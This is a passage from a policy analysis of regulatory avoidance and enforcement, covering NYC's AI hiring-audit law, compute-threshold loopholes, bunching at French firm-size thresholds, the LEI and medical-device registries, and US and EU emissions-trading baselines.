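The students found no posted audit for 95% of the employers, but this doesn't prove that any of them broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It may also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Other employers may never have heard of the law, or may have received a bad audit and withheld it. The study's term for this situation is "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The 18 posted audits would mean 45% compliance if 40 of the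 391 employers used a covered tool, but only 9% if 200 did. Even the 18 may include employers outside the law, since one posted its audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Some of the study's other evidence does suggest avoidance. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These second-hand accounts of unnamed clients can't show how common the practice is, but they fit the incentives. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the chance of detection is 1%, the expected fine for a year is $5,475, and a company's lawyers could reasonably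 fear a discrimination suit more.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its hiring software for jobs in New York City. This lawfully avoids the audit, but applicants may not be better off, because nobody audits the human recruiters who replace the software.

### What the state's auditors found

New York State's Comptroller, its chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. DLA Piper reports that when the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints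 was therefore almost no evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. But as Timko and Schmidt explain, the 32 came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review could have included an employer that had posted nothing.

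The department responded that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second claim is weak, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding unreported violations, the two steps that would probably have raised the chance of detection the most.

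Enforcement may have become stricter since then. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. If the study also counted the employers that use them, researchers would have the total they now lack. The city also relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

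### Four forms of avoidance

A company can avoid a rule without hiding completely.

| Form of avoidance | AI rules exposed to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring oneself outside the definition | New York City's hiring law; the EU's exemption for systems that do minor tasks | Common in New York City, but nobody knows how many of the claims are false; only predicted in the EU |
| Staying just under a numerical line | The compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26; New York State's $500 million revenue test | Predicted |
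| Dividing an activity or a company | The same thresholds; US limits on chips for Chinese users | Predicted for training runs; alleged for chip purchases through front companies |
| Filing entries too vague to use | New York City's bias audits; developers' published safety documents | Observed in New York City, though the motive is unclear |

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) predicts that developers could stay under compute thresholds by using techniques that make a model more capable without much extra training compute. It would be hard to prove that a developer did this to avoid the rules, because the same techniques save money and a developer might use them even if no law mentioned compute.

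The RAISE Act makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by splitting up. Its revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it. Its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that each did half of a training run could count as one developer if the state proved that they had coordinated. But the revenue test doesn't include investors that don't control the developer, so a start-up can stay off the register even if a giant company pays for its training run.

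Vague entries are the hardest form of avoidance to classify, because the rules often allow them. New York City lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the posted audits omitted 20% of their impact ratios for this reason. One audit gave no ratios for race. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two audits of the same tool could both follow the rules and still disagree. Under the RAISE Act, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years, so investigators can ask for it.

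### How to measure bunching

If companies adjust their size or activity to stay under a legal threshold, an unusually high number of cases should appear just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they estimate how many cases would have been there without the rule and subtract that from the number they observe.

France is the best-known example. A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, compared the number of firms of each size with a smooth curve called a power law, which firm sizes usually follow:

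expected number of firms with n employees = A × n^(−β)

A sets the height of the curve and β how steeply it falls. Suppose that β is 2 and that 1,000 firms have 45 employees. The curve then predicts about 843 firms with 49 employees (1,000 × (45/49)^2). If tax records show 1,400, the excess is 557. (These numbers are invented.)

In the real data, the bulge began at about 46 employees, the number of firms fell sharply at 50, and there were fewer firms than expected above that threshold. Garicano and colleagues concluded that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would and could lower French output by 3.4%.

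The method depends on estimating what the curve would have looked like without the rule. According to *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money-laundering alerts, researchers usually assume that people move cases in only one direction and not very far, and that cases well away from the cutoff show the curve's natural shape. Another policy with the same cutoff can mislead researchers. In France, some subsidies for small firms end at around 50 employees, so a firm might stay at 49 to keep its subsidy rather than to avoid a works council.

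### Firms that were small only on paper

French employers wrote their own headcounts on their tax returns, and the tax office rarely checked them because they generally didn't affect the tax owed. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt the headcounts from social security records, which list each employee separately. The peak at 49 employees disappeared, because many firms had grown past 50 and kept declaring 49 or fewer.

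The false figures seem to have let firms avoid works councils. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council or had organised an election for one, compared with about 60% of those that declared just over 50. There was no such jump at 50 when firms were sorted by their rebuilt size, although the law required a measure much closer to that size. Nobody had checked the declared figures, but Askenazy and colleagues suggest that they became the reference registry for labour law because unions and employees could look up no others.

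The two teams disagree about how much of the bunching was real. Garicano and colleagues also used social security data and still saw a drop at 50, though a less distinct one. Askenazy and colleagues matched the time periods more carefully and included jobs that the official full-time figures leave out, so their result seems more reliable. They also found that firms declaring 49 employees kept growing about as fast as firms just above the line, which suggests the rules changed paperwork more than they slowed growth.

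Bunching just below a threshold is common elsewhere but not inevitable. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found 49,631 more public purchases than expected just below Colombia's threshold for small purchases. These extra purchases made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the threshold. By contrast, *Adults in the room* (2023) found no visible bunching among small Norwegian firms below the revenue threshold for a compulsory audit.

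### Do AI training runs bunch?

No published study appears to have measured bunching in AI training runs, and the public data could not support one. French researchers had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms, while Epoch AI's list has only 33 models above 10^25 operations. Developers planned most of those models before the EU's duties began.

The errors in the estimates are also too large to show whether developers are stopping just below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues showed that if firm sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the bulge below 50 employees would be almost impossible to see. Epoch's most precise estimates have a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly twofold. If ten developers had all stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, Epoch's estimates would place some above the American threshold and some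 below it.

Developers' own logs would be precise enough to show whether models are bunching just below the EU's compute threshold, but official notifications cover only models that reach it. Officials would need compute figures for all models from perhaps a third of the threshold upwards, and even then they might wait years for enough cases.

### Telling confusion from gaming

A wrong entry doesn't prove dishonesty. In France, the declared headcount exactly matched the reconstructed one in only 10% to 20% of firms with 30 to 70 employees. About half of the firms declared too few employees even when they were far from any threshold and had nothing to gain. Rounding and uncertainty about whether to count trainees may explain much of this.

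The pattern of the errors showed that some firms were under-reporting deliberately. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Firms were also unusually likely to leave out exactly enough employees to declare 49 (one if they had 50, two if they had 51, and so on), which honest mistakes would not explain.

Some firms near the threshold were probably still confused. The share with works councils rose once at 50 declared employees and again at 51, perhaps because some employers thought the duty started at 51. The rules were also hard to apply. In one profit-sharing dispute, one auditor calculated that a firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while another calculated 49.98. France's highest civil court didn't settle the matter until 2017.

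The same test could work for compute, because the EU lets developers choose how to estimate it. If a developer used a method that gives higher estimates for its small models, and one that gives lower estimates only for models near 10^25 floating-point operations, an official would have good reason to ask why. A single low estimate would not prove that the developer was avoiding the rule.

### Remedies tried elsewhere

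The French case shows how much a record from another source can reveal. Labour inspectors had not been comparing declared sizes with social security data to choose which firms to visit, and Askenazy and colleagues suggest that they could. Cloud bills and chip sales could provide a similar check on AI training. For hiring tools, vendors' customer lists would show who has a tool but not how much weight they give it, and many vendors are outside New York City's jurisdiction.

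Employees know things that no outside record contains. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. The RAISE Act offers no reward. Even if it adopted the commission's terms, an engineer who exposed a single first violation would receive nothing, because the fine for a first violation can't exceed $1 million.

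Anti-avoidance clauses make it illegal to deliberately sidestep a rule. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. Lawmakers could likewise prohibit splitting a training run to stay under a threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company split the run for that purpose, which might be impossible without internal messages.

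A definition can also leave companies less to decide. *Null Compliance* recommends that New York City cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result, and collect the audits in one place. This would end most disputes about coverage, but it would also remove a reason for employers to rely less on the software. Connecticut has taken a middle course with a law that, from October 2027, will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Employers will still have to judge what is substantial, but their notices must give the tool's trade name, so applicants and researchers can compare how different employers treat the same product.

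Other businesses can check registration before they deal with a company, as financial firms already do with some of their clients. A job site could refuse to advertise a New York City job until the employer linked to its audit or signed a statement that it used no covered tool. An employer could still lie, but that would be a false statement an investigator could test, rather than an ambiguous blank.

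## How registries of companies and medical devices were built

Financial regulators have tried this kind of check on a very large scale. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to refuse to trade for any company that lacks a code in a worldwide register. This lets an authority enforce registration through the investment firms it supervises. The register grew out of a stopgap for a single American rule. Two registers of medical devices, one in the United States and one in the EU, depended more on manufacturers and on deadlines that the authorities kept moving.

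### One company under several names

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators could not quickly add up what other institutions stood to lose, partly because each institution used its own names and numbers for the companies it dealt with. In its *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, describes how this problem distorted Italy's central credit register. The register identified foreign borrowers only by name and country, so one bank might report a loan to "ABC S.A." and another might report a loan to the same company as "ABC Société anonyme". If each had lent €50 million, the register would show two borrowers owing that amount instead of one owing €100 million.

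The remedy was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one company, fund or other organisation. Anyone can look up a code for free and find the holder's name, its address and, since 2017, information about its parent companies. G20 leaders endorsed the plan in June 2012, but the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the system, was not set up until 2014.

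### An interim code in the final format

The United States needed codes sooner, because a rule of January 2012 required a single LEI for each party to a swap, which is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In March the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates swaps, invited companies to bid to issue an interim version. Four applied, and each demonstrated its system live to the commission's staff. On 23 July the commission chose a joint bid from DTCC and SWIFT, which already handled trade records and payment messages for banks. On 21 August, less than six months after the call for bids, the CFTC (2012) announced that registration was open.

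The CFTC's *Availability of a Legal Entity Identifier Meeting the Requirements of the Regulations* (2012) appointed the two companies for two years. They could charge enough to recover their costs but not make a profit. They had to publish the codes and the data behind them, and hand everything to the global system free of charge once it existed. The order barred them from using the name "LEI" on their website or logo, although the code had to follow the international LEI standard from the first day.

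Because of that last condition, nobody had to register again. In 2013 the international committee of regulators that oversees the system accepted the interim codes, and companies kept the same 20 characters. DTCC continued as one of many competing issuers. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018) shows that DTCC's subsidiary, Business Entity Data, managed about 346,000 codes at the end of 2017, more than any other issuer.

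### The rush before January 2018

Until 2017 the register grew fairly slowly. Under new EU trading rules, from 3 January 2018 an investment firm could not carry out a reportable trade for an eligible client before it had the client's code. In October 2017 the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explained in a briefing, *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)*, that firms had to check that the code had the right format, appeared in the global database and belonged to the client. Charities and trusts that traded through a firm also needed a code.

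| Quarter | New codes | Total at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | – | 566,000 |
| October to December 2017 | 387,000 | 953,000 |
| January to March 2018 | 167,000 | More than 1.1 million |
| April to June 2018 | 71,000 | Nearly 1.2 million |

The total rose by 68% in the last quarter of 2017, to far more than the 710,000 GLEIF had forecast. On some days in December, issuers handed out more than 10,000 codes.

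On 20 December, two weeks before the deadline, ESMA (2017) announced that it would ease the rules for six months because some firms still would not have codes for all their clients in time. A firm could serve a client without a code if it first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. Trading venues could temporarily report their own codes in place of those of non-EU companies whose shares or bonds they listed. Ten weeks earlier, ESMA had written that it would not accept any solution that would "waive or mitigate" the duty to report those companies' codes, because supervisors need them to work out which country is responsible for a bond or derivative.

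The easing probably did little to weaken the incentive to register. By the time ESMA announced it, LEI issuers had already created most of the quarter's codes for clients who expected a complete ban. The easing also kept part of the ban, since a client who refused to start an application still could not trade. ESMA ended the easing on schedule after 2 July 2018. Its *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) reports a significant increase in coverage among both clients and issuers of securities.

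Regulators could not have contacted all those clients. The EU had about 10,000 investment firms with potentially several million customers, according to the Financial Stability Board's review. Each firm already knew its own customers and would lose their business if they stayed unregistered, so it had a reason to press them to register. The chance of detection, discussed earlier for companies that stay silent, was close to 100% because the rule applied whenever a client tried to trade.

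The resulting register covers some markets almost completely but hardly covers most of the economy. In 2019, the Financial Stability Board estimated that 2% to 7% of eligible companies in Canada, the EU and the United States had codes. Yet in most of the Board's member jurisdictions, codes identified the reporting party for close to 100% of privately negotiated derivatives by value. The second figure matters much more to a regulator watching derivatives, but someone looking up an ordinary supplier will usually not find it in the register.

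### Codes that lapse

A company has to renew its code every year by confirming its details and paying a fee. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3,106,013 "active" codes in mid-2026, but that total includes lapsed ones. Only 1,926,977, or 62%, were in good standing. The worldwide renewal rate was almost 71% in 2019, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, and 57.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to GLEIF.

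The fees explain part of this. In 2019 most companies could get a first code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less a year. A company that trades once would pay up to $515 to keep its code current for ten years (65 + 9 × 50), but if it never renewed, it would pay up to $65 and keep the same code. Many companies told the Financial Stability Board that they bore the cost while regulators and large banks got most of the benefit.

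Price can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese organisations paid nothing in 2019 and China had the highest lapse rate in mid-2026, at 97.8%. ESMA's briefing also requires an investment firm to keep its own record up to date but not to check that a client has done so, so a client with a lapsed code can go on trading. Where EU law does require renewal, companies comply. Among some 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts, less than 1% of the codes in the reports had lapsed.

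A lapsed entry can cause worse problems than an outdated address. If a company changes its name and doesn't update its record, an issuer may give it a second code, and regulators will again have one borrower with two identities. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) puts the duplicate rate below 0.2%. It also reports that anyone can challenge an entry, and that issuers take three days on average to close a challenge. But an issuer generally needs the company's agreement to change a record, and a company that stopped renewing years ago may not reply.

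The register's ownership data is its weakest part, although regulators wanted to add up exposures to whole groups as well as single companies. By mid-2026 nearly every holder had filed something about its parents. Of these, 89% reported having no direct parent under the accounting definition used. About 4% named a parent with a code, 4% had a parent without one, and the rest gave no public answer. Issuers had fully confirmed only 51% of the recorded links to direct parents against outside evidence. The trading ban does little to help, because a holding company that never trades has no broker to turn it away. An official in New York who needed to add affiliates' revenue to an AI developer's own would face the same gap.

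### American device codes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted identifiers for a different reason. If a manufacturer discovers a fault in an artificial hip, hospitals need to know which patients received that model, but a name such as "hip system, size 4" may fit dozens of products. The FDA published its rule on unique device identifiers on 24 September 2013.

Each identifier has two parts. The first identifies the manufacturer and the version of the device, and the second gives details such as the batch, serial number or expiry date. The manufacturer gets its codes from an FDA-accredited agency, prints them on the label and enters the first part in a public database, which doesn't record where each hip implant went. A hospital can find the affected patients only if its staff scanned the label and saved the code when they used the device.

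The FDA did not demand all this at once. FDA guidance describes a seven-year schedule based mainly on the risk class of the device:

| Devices | First deadline for labels and database entries |
|---|---|
| Class III, the highest risk, such as pacemakers | September 2014 |
| Implants and life-supporting devices in lower classes | September 2015 |
| Other class II devices, such as infusion pumps | September 2016 |
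| Other class I devices, the lowest risk, such as bandages | September 2018 |

The FDA postponed the last deadline more than once. Early in 2018 it announced a two-year delay, citing policy and technical problems that it had to solve before the data would be reliable, as MedTech Dive reported. In mid-2020, RAPS (2020), a professional body for regulatory staff, reported another delay to 24 September 2022, which the FDA attributed to the complexity of the system and the need to concentrate on COVID-19. FDAnews' *FDA Delays New UDI Requirements Until September 2022* counted this as the third postponement under the rule.

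A final extension gave the two duties different deadlines. Labels still had to carry codes starting in September 2022, according to Reed Tech's *Update on FDA Class I UDI as of July 22, 2022* (2022), but manufacturers had until 8 December to fill in the database. The FDA also decided not to enforce the database duty for class I products it regards as consumer health products, MedTech Dive reported. Low-risk devices therefore reached the database more than four years late, and some may never appear in it.

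Formally, these delays were promises not to enforce the rule. The FDA could make them quickly, without reopening the duties for more dangerous products. The 2020 delay excluded implants and life-supporting devices, even those in class I. A bandage missing from the database matters much less than an untraceable pacemaker, so staging the rule by risk limited the harm from the delays. In the meantime, manufacturers used their own catalogue numbers and could keep certain older FDA numbers on labels. FDA guidance ended that allowance for devices labelled from 24 September 2023.

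### Europe's unfinished database

In 2017, the EU passed regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests. Both relied on a new database called EUDAMED, with six modules covering companies, devices, certificates, market surveillance, serious incidents and clinical studies. The legislators wanted the European Commission to be able to declare the database ready by 25 March 2020. The Commission made its first such declaration in November 2025, for four modules.

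The regulations delayed the duties to use EUDAMED until six months after the Commission declared it functional, so manufacturers did not have to use a database that wasn't ready. The EU did not tie duties to a database's readiness in its rules on high-risk AI systems. Until the EUDAMED duties began, companies kept registering with national authorities under the older arrangements, and an inspector in one country had no complete European list to search.

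The same clause held back parts that already worked, because the original text required an audit to find the whole database functional before any of it became compulsory. The Commission opened the company module in December 2020 and the modules for devices and certificates in October 2021, but their use remained voluntary while work continued on the rest. By May 2025 the regulation on medical devices required codes on the labels of new devices in every risk class, yet no manufacturer had to enter the matching record in EUDAMED.

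In 2024 the legislators changed the condition so that the Commission could bring in modules separately, as a summary on Mondaq explains. In July 2025, *Medtech manufacturers urged not to delay addressing EUDAMED mandates* (Law, 2025) still gave 1 January 2026 as the start date for the first four modules, but that date slipped again. The Commission issued its decision on 26 November 2025, after an independent audit that *EUDAMED modules compulsory from May 2026* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) describes. The six-month notice period began when the decision was published the next day.

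Four EUDAMED modules, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to the industry association MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* (2026). The modules for serious incidents and clinical studies were still to follow, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025). So the EU has started with the lists of companies and products, and incident reports still go through national systems.

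A manufacturer now needs a company registration number before it can enter a device in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, and it must enter a new device before first selling it in the EU. Manufacturers got more time to enter devices already on the market. Some companies will have to enter information in EUDAMED that they previously gave to a national authority. The consultancy Maven Profserv expects EUDAMED to replace the national databases only gradually.

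### Why the results differed

| | Company codes | US device codes | EUDAMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the identifier | Competing organisations that GLEIF accredits | Agencies that the FDA accredits | Agencies that the Commission designates (devices); national authorities (companies) |
| Who pays | The company, at registration and every year | The manufacturer pays for codes; the FDA pays for the database | The manufacturer pays for codes; the Commission pays for the database |
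| What a missing entry blocks | In the EU, a trade through an investment firm | Lawful sale by the manufacturer, if the duty applies, but hospitals need not check | First sale of a new device; importers must check that it is registered |
| What served in the meantime | An interim code in the final format | Catalogue numbers and older FDA numbers | National registration |
| Who corrects errors | The issuer, usually with the company's agreement | The manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't respond | The manufacturer, under the supervision of national authorities |

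The trading ban is the most plausible reason company codes spread so fast. Issuers created more than three quarters of 2017's codes in the three months before the ban began, and demand fell as soon as it took effect. American hospitals can buy a device without looking it up, so the FDA has to find missing entries itself. Importers now check registrations in EUDAMED, but this check is too new to judge, and it doesn't cover manufacturers based in the EU, because they don't need an importer.

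The choice of stopgap probably mattered too. The CFTC's stopgap was a small version of the final system, so work on the interim code was also work on the permanent one. Europe's national device registers kept the market running but did little to advance a common database. They may have made the delay easier to tolerate, though there is no direct evidence that they slowed anyone's work in Brussels. The requirement to finish all six modules explains more of the delay, at least for the years when working modules were available but optional.

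Who pays seems to explain little about how quickly companies register. Companies had to buy their own codes and still rushed to get them when they needed the codes to trade. The annual fee matters more for keeping registrations current, and it does the most damage where nobody checks for renewal.

Three cases can't prove any of this. They differ in the five ways shown in the table and in others, so several explanations fit the same results. A basic company record is little more than a name and an address, whereas EUDAMED has to connect devices, certificates, incidents and clinical studies. The pandemic disrupted the device authorities, but it came after the rush for company codes. Success is also measured by the number of codes for companies and by missed dates for devices. All three registers survived, so they provide little evidence about projects that governments abandoned.

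Comparisons within one system are more informative. In 2019, about 91% of EU credit institutions had a company code, compared with 26% (330 of 1,261) of the American banks and savings associations that one federal regulator supervised. EU rules required the code for many kinds of trade and report, while American bank regulators mostly asked for it only if a bank already had one. The difference fits the view that requiring registration increases coverage. But many of the American banks were small and may have had little need to trade derivatives, and banks already had another identifier from the Federal Reserve, so even this comparison overstates the effect of the EU rules.

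## Emissions trading with and without measured baselines

A register of companies or devices only has to identify them. A law that limits a quantity, such as tons of pollution, also needs a baseline, the measured starting level against which lawmakers set the limit. The United States calculated the limits for its sulphur dioxide market from fuel records that power companies had already filed. The European Union set the first limits for its carbon dioxide market without verified emissions figures for the sites concerned, and collected those figures after trading began.

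In both markets, an allowance permits one ton of emissions. The authority issues a fixed number of allowances, and a company can sell any it doesn't need. If the authority issues more than companies would have needed without a limit, the limit does not reduce emissions.

### How an American power plant got its allowances

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in November 1990. Its emissions limits took effect in 1995. Phase I covered 263 generating units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants, according to EPA's *What is the cause of the large decrease in electric utility emissions*. Phase II, which began in 2000, added nearly every unit above 25 megawatts.

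As EPA's *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet* explains, a unit's baseline was the average amount of fuel it burned in a year from 1985 to 1987, measured by heat content in millions of British thermal units (mmBtu). The agency multiplied this by a fixed emission rate, 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per mmBtu in Phase I and 1.2 pounds in Phase II. An American ton is 2,000 pounds, so:

allowances per year = baseline × emission rate / 2,000

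Suppose a large coal unit burned 38, 40 and 42 million mmBtu in the three years. Its baseline was 40 million, which gave it 50,000 allowances a year in Phase I and 24,000 in Phase II. If its coal released 4 pounds per mmBtu, it had been emitting 80,000 tons a year. Each year from 1995, its owner had to cut 30,000 tons, buy 30,000 allowances or do some of each.

This formula rewards past fuel use but not past pollution. A unit that had burned equally large amounts of cleaner coal would also have received 50,000 allowances. (For many of the cleaner units, the Phase II formulas did use the emission rate of 1985.)

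Congress also fixed the total number of basic allowances. EPA's *Technical Documentation for the 1998 Reallocation of Allowances* (1998) shows that the Phase II formulas produced claims for 9.87 million basic allowances a year from 2010, and that the agency scaled these down to the legal limit of 8.9 million. The hypothetical unit's 24,000 allowances would shrink to about 21,600, before a small deduction for auctions. An error in one unit's favour therefore reduced other units' allowances without raising the total.

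### A database written into law

The U.S. Code defines the baseline as the fuel use that the Department of Energy had recorded on its Form 767. The power companies had supplied those figures themselves, but they had little reason to exaggerate because the fuel was burned years before Congress attached valuable allowances to it.

EPA gathered the figures in the National Allowance Data Base, with a separate record for each combination of boiler and generator. For any unit in the database, federal regulations define the official 1985 emission rate as the value EPA entered in the field "SO2RTE", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations.

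Congress gave EPA until the end of 1991 to correct the data for Phase II and barred courts from reviewing the corrections. The agency issued the Phase II allocations in March 1993, almost seven years before companies needed them. Even so, EPA proposed in the Federal Register (1996) to revise some units' allowances because of lawsuits, its own errors and newer information.

Politics also shaped the allocation of allowances, even though the data were good. The statute sets allowances for individual power stations by name, and the U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements* has a special rule for small, old units whose owner served fewer than 78,000 customers. Phase I units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year until 1999.

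### When a monitor stops working

Past fuel records determined the allowances, but companies also had to measure their current emissions. Phase I units needed continuous monitors in their chimneys by November 1993, more than a year before the limits began. Companies send the readings to EPA every quarter, and the agency checks them for quality and completeness.

A company might be tempted to leave a broken monitor unrepaired. Under the 1990 law, if an owner can't provide satisfactory data for a period, EPA must treat the unit as if it had run without pollution controls. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the detailed rule, which becomes harsher as a monitor becomes less reliable.

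Suppose a unit emits 3 tons an hour and its sulphur dioxide monitor fails for 100 hours, during which it really emits 300 tons. Its normal reading is 400 parts per million. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 500, the 95th was 550 and the highest reading was 700. The most the unit could ever produce is 2,000. If the flow of gas stays constant, the rule gives these results:

| Share of operating hours with valid readings | Reading that replaces the missing ones | Tons charged |
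|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 hours | 375 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 hours | 413 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 hours | 525 |
| Below 80% | Highest the unit could produce | 1,500 |

If the monitor is reliable, the company fills a short gap with the average of the readings just before and after it. An ordinary fault therefore costs almost nothing, while months of neglect can multiply the recorded emissions. A company could still gain from a gap if its equipment for removing sulphur had failed and its real emissions were above the substitute figure. It couldn't do this often, though, because each gap lowers the monitor's reliability and makes the next one more expensive.

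A company that ends the year short of allowances owes a penalty, originally $2,000 per excess ton. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $3,152 by 2006, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*. The U.S. Code makes the penalty payable "without demand", so EPA doesn't have to send a bill first. The company also loses one future allowance for each excess ton. In the mid-1990s an allowance cost less than $200, so an owner who was 100 tons over could spend under $20,000 on allowances or owe $200,000 and still have to make up the 100 tons. Monitors in the chimneys also made detection likely.

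### Compliance, and a limit that stopped mattering

EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* found that all 431 units subject to the sulphur dioxide limits that year, including some that companies had brought in early, held enough allowances to cover their emissions. The units used 5.45 million allowances, about 65% of those issued for the year. The rest kept their value because companies could save them for the stricter second phase.

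The units covered in 1995 emitted 5.3 million tons that year, down from 9.7 million in 1990, so the 35% surplus doesn't show that Congress had been far too generous. The programme was not the only cause of the fall, since the deregulation of railways had also made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport.

Measured baselines also left room for avoidance. The Federal Register (1995) describes how a Phase I unit could generate less electricity, keep its unused allowances, and let a unit outside Phase I make up the difference, which would only have moved the pollution. Congress had foreseen this and included rules for units that fell below their baselines.

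By 2021 emissions under the programme were down to 936,000 tons, 94% below 1990, and EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) again reports full compliance. That is only about a tenth of the 8.95 million allowances issued each year, so the programme's limit can't explain the more recent reductions. EPA attributes the long decline to a combination of regulation, market factors and changes in the industry. The limit doesn't prevent increases either. E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* reports that sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons. The accurate baseline from the 1980s gave the programme a fair starting point, but a limit can stop constraining emissions if it isn't lowered as they fall.

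### Europe's first allowances

The EU's carbon market opened in January 2005 with a three-year pilot phase for more than 11,000 power stations and factories. Each government decided how many allowances its sites would get, subject to the European Commission's approval. The governments had reasonable figures for national emissions, but the market covered only 30% to 70% of each country's total, and nobody had needed separate figures for those sites before.

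Officials therefore asked companies for their past emissions. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, report that the data collection, carried out in 2004, was largely voluntary and too rushed for officials to verify the data as much as they wanted. Companies knew that higher past emissions could bring them more allowances. Ellerman and Buchner warn against exaggerating this problem, because officials compared the figures with other information and companies had reason to object to rivals' inflated claims. Governments also defined baselines differently. They averaged emissions over anywhere from two to six years, the United Kingdom sometimes let companies drop their lowest year, and the Czech Republic sometimes used 2004 figures instead of an average.

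American power companies had also reported their own figures. The main difference was that they had reported their fuel use before it could earn them allowances, whereas European companies reported their emissions knowing that the figures could affect how many allowances they received.

The Commission cut the governments' plans by 290 million allowances over the three years, or nearly 100 million a year. It could tell that some plans were too generous, but not by how much, because it had no verified emissions data.

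### Four days in April 2006

In the first year, traders knew roughly how many allowances existed but not how much the sites were emitting. On Monday 24 April 2006 an allowance cost €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their sites had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances permitted. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported similar surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday the price had fallen 54%, to €13.35.

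The Commission published the site-by-site data on 15 May. After updates to October, the data showed that governments had issued 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005 and sites had emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes, a surplus of 81.3 million, or 3.9%. The surplus was about 8% when allowances that governments had set aside for new sites, auctions and other purposes were included. In a later version of their paper, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) put the surplus for 2005 and 2006 together at about 3%.

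Results varied widely around the average. Lithuania's sites needed only about half of their allowances, while British sites emitted 18% more than theirs covered. Power and heat producers across the EU were slightly short of allowances, and every other major industry had a surplus.

The price held near €15 until late September and then fell again. It dropped below €1 in early 2007 and ended that year at a few cents. Companies couldn't carry pilot-phase allowances into 2008, so any they didn't need would soon be worthless. Contracts for 2008 allowances, which belonged to the next phase, still cost more than €20.

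### Too many allowances, or real cuts?

The surplus looked like proof that governments had handed out too many allowances. Ellerman and Buchner argue that it proves much less, because a company that cuts its emissions also ends up with spare allowances. By their definition, over-allocation means issuing more allowances than companies would have needed if the market had never existed. The surplus then has two parts:

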